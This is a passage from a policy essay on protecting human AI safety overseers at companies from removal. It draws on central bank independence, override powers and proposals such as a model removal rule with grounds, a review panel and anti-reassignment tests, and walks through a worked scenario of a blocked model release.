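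Katz and Miran (2024) complain that independence can give central banks "power without accountability", and blame the Fed for a series of expensive mistakes. People still disagree about whether the Fed performed well, even with monthly inflation figures to judge it by, so critics of an AI overseer will have even more trouble making their case.

Overcaution also causes losses. In the earlier example, avoiding a serious harm is worth 1,000 units and a release is worth 20, so the overseer should block a model if the chance of harm is above 2 per cent. Approving a model with a 5 per cent chance loses 50 − 20 = 30 units on average, while blocking one with a 1 per cent chance loses 20 − 10 = 10. Protection that prevents one such approval is therefore worthwhile only if it leads to fewer than three such unnecessary blocks.

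The company can lift a mistaken block later but may not be able to undo a release, which favours caution. However, a long block could delay a useful medical tool, and the patients it would have helped are as hard to identify as the people a prevented accident would have harmed.

Bank supervision offers a little reassurance. Addis Fortune (2020) summarises research finding that independent supervisors' tougher oversight did not make banks less efficient or less profitable. But those banks were already operating, whereas an AI overseer can stop a product before anyone has used it.

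Dividing the overseer's job may help prevent capture. Fraccaroli's *Supervisory Governance, Capture and Non-Performing Loans* sets out the argument that winning over two supervisors is harder than winning over one. But if both overseers must approve every release, either one can block a release by being overcautious.

Protecting an overseer from removal also limits the people who are supposed to be in charge. This is a serious objection when the overseer is a government regulator, because those people are elected politicians, and voters may reasonably want more risk than the regulator does. Bailey's answer for the Bank of England is that Parliament sets its objectives and can change them. The objection is weaker in a company, where the protection limits shareholders. Those who bought their shares knowing about the protection have accepted it, and most of the people a dangerous model might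 harm have no vote in the company.

### When should unelected officials have this power?

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed conditions for delegating power to independent agencies. He wrote about the state, but most of the conditions are useful for companies too.

| Tucker's condition | Interest rates | Release of AI models |
|---|---|---|
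| Lawmakers can specify the goal | Yes, usually as an inflation target | Only for named dangers or tests |
| Public preferences are stable, and a major social cost is at stake | Broadly yes | The cost could be very large, but views on acceptable risk are unsettled |
| Politicians would struggle to keep their own promises | Yes | Yes, and so would companies |
| The tools should work, and outside experts can judge their use | Mostly | Tests are imperfect, and many experts work for AI companies |
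| Officials make no major choices about values or about who gains and loses | Disputed | Unlikely under a broad mandate, more plausible under a narrow one |
| The legislature is able to oversee the agency | Yes | Only if it can see confidential test results |
| Public esteem gives officials a reason to pursue the goal | Usually | Too early to tell |

AI oversight clearly meets the condition about broken promises, which are the usual reason for protecting overseers. It does worst on the conditions that require a clear goal and reliable tools. Deciding whether a model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent could meet most of the conditions. Tucker's approach would leave elected politicians to decide whether society is ready for a model that will replace many office workers, because that decision could not meet most of them.

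### Overruling an overseer without dismissing them

An override power lets a government openly reverse an independent body's decision without removing its officials. When Britain gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1998, the Treasury kept a reserve power to direct monetary policy, which no government has used. The Treasury may use the power only if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it, and must consult the governor first. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do.

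The Treasury has three other powers to direct the Bank. It can require the Bank to comply with international obligations and direct it in a crisis that puts public money at risk. It also has a general power from 1946, which requires only that a direction be in the public interest but no longer covers monetary policy or the supervision of individual firms. In *Executive Override of Central Banks in the United States and the United Kingdom*, Skinner and Salib judge all four powers by Tucker's test for an override, which should be "transparent, subject to legislative scrutiny, constrained by clear criteria, and in practice rare". The 1946 power does worst because its criteria are vague and scrutiny is not required.

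The same distinction came up in 2022, when the British government planned to let the Treasury make financial regulators change their rules on matters of significant public interest. The Bank's head of supervision warned that ministers could then override a decision just because they took a different view. The government dropped the plan.

Skinner and Salib suggest that a narrow, public power to override a central bank may make the bank more independent. The United States has no such power over monetary policy, and its presidents have used private pressure instead. During the Vietnam War, Lyndon Johnson told the Fed's chair that "you won't print the money I need". A formal override would have given a president a lawful way to get lower rates, but the president would have had to take responsibility for using it.

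Canada's experience supports them. In 1961, its government tried to remove the central bank's governor, James Coyne, through an act of parliament. The Senate rejected the bill, and Coyne resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the understanding that the government could overrule the bank, but only by a public directive. Parliament put this into law in 1967, and no government has issued a directive. Rasminsky himself wanted the override because it made clear that the bank was responsible for its policy unless the government publicly overruled it.

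Two countries with strong parliaments are not much evidence, and their governments might have left their central banks alone anyway. A government can also threaten in private to use an override. Nixon wanted Burns to take responsibility for low interest rates, so he would have had little reason to use a public override.

In the overseer model, replacing the power to dismiss with a power to overrule makes the overseer more willing to block, but it can also make each block less likely to stand. The overseer described earlier, who faces a 50 per cent chance of dismissal and a compliant successor, blocks only above a 12 per cent chance of harm. If the insider can overrule but not dismiss, the overseer has nothing personal to lose and blocks at 2 per cent. But overruling someone is easier than dismissing them, so the insider may do it more often, say 80 per cent of the time.

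| Chance of serious harm | Blocks that last, with dismissal | Blocks that last, with an override |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0%, because the overseer approves | 20% |
| 15% | 50% | 20% |

The override improves the result for the moderately dangerous model and worsens it for the more dangerous one. It improves both results only if the insider uses it less than half the time. Either way, the overseer's honest objection is on record, which could matter to courts and regulators later.

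How often insiders use an override depends on what they risk by using it. A finance minister who overrules a central bank risks a fall in the currency and a difficult debate in parliament, whereas a chief executive who publicly overrules a safety overseer might see the share price rise. A central bank can also reverse a rate cut at its next meeting, but a company may be unable to withdraw a model it has released. Publicity alone therefore restrains an AI company less than it restrains a government, and an override for AI would need a further deterrent or delay to protect anyone.

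## What should a removal rule for an AI safety overseer contain?

If a rule only forbids dismissing an AI safety overseer over a safety decision, a chief executive can still get rid of the overseer in several other ways, such as reassignment. The rule has to cover those too, along with who chooses the successor and what happens to a blocked model in the meantime. Researchers have proposed parts of this rule, but there is little evidence for some of them, and strong protection makes it harder to replace an overseer who is bad at the job.

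### Existing proposals

Caputo would give company safety teams three protections that independent US agencies have had: limits on removal, appointments that the board must ratify, and separate funding. The money would come from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth. The Supreme Court has since let the president dismiss the heads of most such agencies, but that ruling does not stop a private company from promising its own staff protection from removal. Caputo does not specify the grounds for removal or who would decide whether they are met.

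*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) makes the clearest proposal on grounds for removal. It would allow a board member to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never for a substantive decision. The paper also notes that management can disband an internal ethics board at any time. A rule against removing individual members would not have stopped Google from closing an outside AI advisory council a week after announcing it.

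Rosenbacke and colleagues test a supervisor's independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and "who pays the pension". They propose an outside body of five to seven people who serve fixed three-year terms. Only a majority of the other members could remove a member. Their pay would come from a fund that gets no more than 20 per cent of its money from any one contributor. But this body would only judge companies' public statements about who controls their systems, and could not stop a model.

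The same proposal gives that power to a separate team of supervisors inside each company. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the company could not dismiss the person who holds it, because that person would not report to the chief executive. That is not enough protection, because a board can dismiss people who report to it, and a company can end an outsider's contract, a danger they mention themselves.

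Internal auditors, who check a company's controls and report to its board, offer a partial model. Schuett (2023) warns in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) suggest in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* combining an in-house audit chief with outside specialists, and requiring a cooling-off period before staff audit controls they helped design. The chief executive's own staff should not investigate an accusation against a safety overseer, but auditors like these would be well placed to do so.

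### A model rule

A removal rule is of little use if the post has no power. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists who can order a halt under various laws and company policies, and its entry for Google DeepMind's safety framework is "No one". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only Anthropic's framework documented a dedicated executive risk officer. A company should therefore begin by naming a person and listing what that person can stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest including training runs above a stated size, releases above a stated level of capability, and AI agents operating outside a sealed test environment.

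The rule below is for a company whose safety head has such a power. "Independent directors" are board members with no job at the company and no large stake in it. The "panel" is a group of three outsiders whom the directors and an outside body, such as a trust, choose in advance. The time limits are judgements, not research findings.

In the last column, "statistical" support comes from studies of many cases, "case-based" support from individual disputes, and "reasoned" support from argument alone.

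| Part | What the rule provides | Failure it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bodies | Independent directors appoint, and the panel decides on removal | One captured body both dismisses an overseer and installs an ally | Statistical, for judges |
| Listed grounds | Serious misconduct, lasting incapacity, a serious conflict of interest, or repeated failure to do basic tasks | Dismissal over a safety decision | Statistical, for judges |
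| Written reasons | The company states the ground and supplies its evidence | Vague reasons such as "changing priorities" | Case-based |
| Notice and hearing | The overseer has 14 days to reply, then a hearing | Dismissal within hours of a decision | Case-based |
| Outside review | An arbitrator can cancel a removal within 30 days of an appeal | A ruling that comes too late or brings only money | Case-based |
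| Continued service | The overseer keeps all powers until the review ends, with one exception | Suspension that has the effect of dismissal | Case-based |
| Long single term | Five years, with no reappointment | Obedience in the hope of renewal | Weak statistical for length, case-based for renewal |
| Successor | A protected deputy takes over, and the panel must approve the permanent choice | A compliant successor who lifts the block | Statistical for the problem, reasoned for the remedy |
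| Pay and budget | Both fixed in advance, with severance pay | Financial pressure | Reasoned |
| Publication | The company publishes the rule, and any removal with its reasons | Quiet removals | Reasoned |
| Barrier to amendment | The panel must consent, with six months' notice, and the sitting overseer keeps the old terms | Rewriting the rule before using it | Case-based |

The best statistical support comes from Melton and Ginsburg's study of judges, which found that rules on selection and removal helped only in combination. It did not test this exact division between bodies. No study has isolated the effect of a for-cause clause on central bank governors or tested any of these parts on AI overseers.

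The list of grounds for removal must specify that refusing an order to approve a model is not misconduct, because Argentina's president treated a similar refusal by the central bank's governor as grounds for dismissal. "Repeated failure to do basic tasks" should have a narrow definition, such as missing three published deadlines in a year. This would allow the removal of an overseer who blocks models by never deciding, but not of one whose decisions are unpopular.

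The company also needs a proper way to contest the overseer's decision, or it will try to remove the overseer instead. Rosenbacke and colleagues would allow a fast appeal and publish every override with a name and a reason. Under the model rule, the independent directors would hear the appeal within 14 days, with advice from outside experts. If anyone lifts a block, the company would have to wait seven days before releasing the model, so that others have time to object.

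The panel may suspend an overseer at once, as an exception to continued service, if it sees documents or other solid evidence of serious misconduct. This is roughly the standard that the EU's Court of Justice applied to Latvia's central bank governor. The suspension lapses after 30 days unless the panel renews it, and any block stays in force.

A five-year term is a compromise, since a shorter one would give the chief executive more chances to influence the choice of overseer, while a much longer one might outlast the overseer's technical knowledge. The evidence on central bank governors' terms is too weak to settle the length. Forbidding reappointment has a clearer purpose, which is to remove the overseer's incentive to please whoever decides on renewal. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, can have their three-year terms renewed twice,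 so they face that incentive before each renewal.

The successor clause matters at least as much as the grounds for dismissal. A company could also respond to the rule by choosing a loyal overseer from the start, as some governments seem to have done with central bank governors, so the panel should approve the first overseer as well as any successor.

Protecting judges' salaries did not make them more independent in Melton and Ginsburg's study, but AI staff often hold unvested shares worth far more than a judge could lose in a pay cut. A safety head should be paid in cash instead of shares and receive severance that does not depend on a promise of silence. For the budget, Schuett and colleagues point to Meta, which funds the trust behind its Oversight Board several years ahead so that Meta cannot use annual funding as leverage.

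The earlier numerical example gives a sense of what the whole rule might achieve. Without protection, the overseer blocked only above a 12 per cent chance of serious harm, although the best threshold was 2 per cent. Suppose the rule cuts the chance of dismissal from 50 to 5 per cent and the personal cost from 100 to 50, and nine in ten blocks survive a dismissal. A block then lasts with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.995, and the overseer blocks if

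0.995(1,000q − 20) > 0.05 × 50

The threshold falls to about 2.3 per cent.

### Removal under another name

Most of that improvement disappears if the chief executive can reassign the overseer instead. Suppose the rule covers only formal dismissal, and the chance of losing the post falls from 50 to just 40 per cent because reassignment remains available. Reassignment would not trigger severance pay or the successor clause, so the overseer blocks only if

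0.6(1,000q − 20) > 0.4 × 100

The threshold is then 8.7 per cent, not 2.3.

A reorganisation can also put the chief executive in charge of safety. After OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, Sam Altman announced within weeks that he would lead a new safety group, according to Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*. That September, OpenAI said the group would become an independent board committee with authority to delay a release. The committee was a stronger arrangement than the original group, but for several months the chief executive had helped lead the body meant to check his company's decisions.

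The Court of Justice judged Latvia's ban on its governor by its effect, not its name, and a company's rule can do the same.

| What the company does | When it counts as removal |
|---|---|
| Reassigns the overseer or puts them on leave | Always, unless the overseer tells the panel in writing that they agree |
| Reorganises the team | If the power to block moves to someone without the same protection |
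| Cuts off access | If the overseer cannot reach a model under review for more than two working days |
| Cuts money, staff or computing power | If the overseer's share of the company's total falls by more than a tenth in a year |
| Presses the overseer to resign | If the panel finds pressure after a private interview, which must follow any resignation within 90 days of a block |

Any of these steps would be void unless the company had first gone through the full removal procedure. If the panel finds that an overseer resigned under pressure, the overseer may return. If the overseer chooses not to, the deputy takes over and the block remains.

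The budget test uses a share because a fixed amount becomes a smaller part of the total as a company grows. If an overseer has 2 per cent of the company's computing power and the total triples, the same allocation is only 0.67 per cent of the new total. OpenAI's promise of computing power to the Superalignment team had the same weakness because it did not cover what the company acquired later.

The tests will sometimes flag innocent changes. A security team may need to close the overseer's account for three days after a real leak. The company could give the overseer supervised access on another machine, or pause the deadline for the decision until access returns. Either is a small burden compared with letting "security" become the standard excuse for cutting off access.

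A company can also keep the overseer in office but redefine which models need approval. The overseer's powers should therefore be as hard to amend as the removal clause.

### Where to put the rule, and who could enforce it

| Form | Who could enforce it | What they could obtain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment contract | The overseer | Usually money, or reinstatement if an arbitrator has that power | The overseer may settle and leave |
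| Company charter | The overseer if a corporate officer, a director or a shareholder | A court ruling on who holds the post | Insiders with enough votes can amend it |
| Trust deed | The trustees, or an enforcer named in the deed | A veto over removal or amendment | It binds the company only through shares or a contract |
| Statute | The overseer, a regulator or both | Reinstatement, fines or a halt to the release | Legislators may weaken it or never pass it |

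A contract is the quickest form of removal rule to write. Its definition of "removal" can include each of the steps in the previous table, so that reassigning the overseer breaches the contract just as dismissal would. But American courts rarely make an employer reinstate someone under an ordinary employment contract. Schuett and colleagues note that even an outside ethics board with binding powers could not force a company to obey, because the company would at worst be liable for breach of contract.

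The rule could require a valid signature from the overseer before any covered model is released, so that no release can happen while the post is vacant or in dispute. Dismissing the overseer would then delay the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could make supervision a condition of their contracts, which would give parties with bargaining power a reason to enforce it.

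A removal rule is harder to ignore in a company's charter than in a contract. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, an officer whose claim to a post is disputed can ask the Court of Chancery to decide who holds it, and the court handles such cases quickly. A company could give its safety head this recourse by making them a corporate officer and writing the removal rule into its charter. Delaware also lets a charter limit the board's powers, though it is uncertain how a court would treat a limit this strict.

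A trust deed can instruct trustees to refuse consent to a removal, or to any step that counts as one, unless the company has followed the procedure. The company must also give the trust the power to block a removal, for example through a special share whose holder must consent under the charter. A trust with a general purpose has no beneficiaries who can sue, so the deed should name someone to act if the trustees do nothing.

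A removal rule can also be part of an agreement with a public authority. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general names only one other person, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. A future agreement could also limit the reasons for replacing him, and the attorney general could then enforce that limit.

A statute could bind companies that would never adopt a removal rule voluntarily. It could presume that any demotion, transfer or loss of access within six months of a block was retaliation, and require the company to prove otherwise. The Supreme Court's ruling on federal regulators would not prevent such a law, which would limit private employers and not the president. Politics is the bigger obstacle. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) describes the state's AI law as taking "a very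 light-touch approach". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for the law's whistleblower protection.

A statute is the natural place for a government overseer's removal rule. Britain, the EU and many American states could enact most of the model rule. Congress could protect a federal regulator's decisions, but it could not protect the regulator's head from removal.

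### A blocked release, day by day

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 15 March. On 1 March, its safety head blocks the release because the model failed a published test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. The chief executive thinks the test is flawed and wants a new safety head by 8 March.

| Date | At-will contract | Full rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The safety head blocks the model | The safety head blocks the model and sends her reasons to the independent directors |
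| 3 March | The company dismisses her and closes her accounts | The chief executive asks the panel to remove her for obstruction, and appeals against the block |
| 5 March | A product executive becomes acting safety head | The panel rejects the request, because a safety decision is not a ground for removal |
| 8 March | The acting head lifts the block | The chief executive tries to move her to a research post. She refuses, so the transfer is void |
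| 15 March | The company releases the model | The independent directors rule on the appeal |

Under the at-will contract, the safety head has the 12 days between her dismissal and the release to find a lawyer and persuade a judge to intervene. Even a successful retaliation claim might not restore her power to block the model.

Under the full rule, the result depends on the evidence about the model. If the directors find that the test was flawed, they publish their reasons and the company releases the model on 22 March, one week late. If they uphold the block, the company has to fix the model. If the fixed model passes a new test on 12 April, the company can release it on 19 April, five weeks late. The safety head keeps her post in both cases.

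Now suppose the overseer really has committed misconduct. On 4 March, the company finds invoices showing that a competitor has been secretly paying her, and the chief executive sends them to the panel. The panel suspends her the next day and her deputy takes over. She has until 18 March to reply, the panel holds a hearing on 22 March, and it dismisses her on 25 March. If she appeals on 8 April, the arbitrator must rule by 8 May.

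The block stays in force while the deputy repeats the test, because a corrupt overseer can still be right about a model. If the model passes on 12 March, the deputy lifts the block and the company can release it on 19 March, four days late. If it fails again, the block remains, because the payments don't affect whether the model is safe.

A minor offence is harder to handle. Suppose the chief executive's staff search the overseer's records for a week and find that she overclaimed travel expenses by a few hundred dollars. The panel probably wouldn't suspend her and might find the offence too minor for dismissal. Even if it dismissed her, she would stay in office until any appeal ended, long after the argument over this model was settled. The search would still be unpleasant, and she might have to pay a lawyer, so the company should cover reasonable legal costs unless the panel finds serious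 misconduct.

### What the rule costs

Delay is the most obvious drawback. In the example, even a mistaken block delays the company by a week. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, and Schuett estimates that an internal audit function alone might have held it up for further weeks or months. A company whose competitors have no such rule would lose customers during that time. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have binding stops take effect only once a set number of companies had signed up.

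Poor performers are a more serious problem, because bad judgement is not a ground for removal. If the directors realise after one year that they chose the wrong person, they have to keep that person for four more. Appeals can correct individual decisions, but they can't make up for an overseer whose decisions the company has to appeal every month.

One solution is a second route to removal that requires no fault. The overseer's term could end early if two-thirds of the independent directors and all three panel members voted for it. The removal would take effect after six months, and existing blocks would stay in force. This weakens the overseer's job security, but the chief executive could not start the process, and nobody could use it to force through next week's release. The route is probably worth including, because a company that cannot remove a bad overseer will be tempted not to appoint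 a strong one.

The panel needs people who understand AI, can judge a misconduct case and have no stake in the company, and few people qualify. Schuett found a similar shortage of people with expertise in both AI and internal audit. The panel could also become too friendly with the company or too protective of the overseer, and a second body set up to watch the panel would carry the same risk. The expense would burden small developers most, although several could share one panel.

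Few companies are likely to accept all of this voluntarily. Schuett and colleagues expected few to create even an outside ethics board with binding powers, because it would reduce their control. But publishing who can dismiss each safety overseer, and for what reasons, would cost a company almost nothing and would not delay releases. Investors, staff and regulators could then question any arrangement that lets the chief executive dismiss an overseer for any reason.
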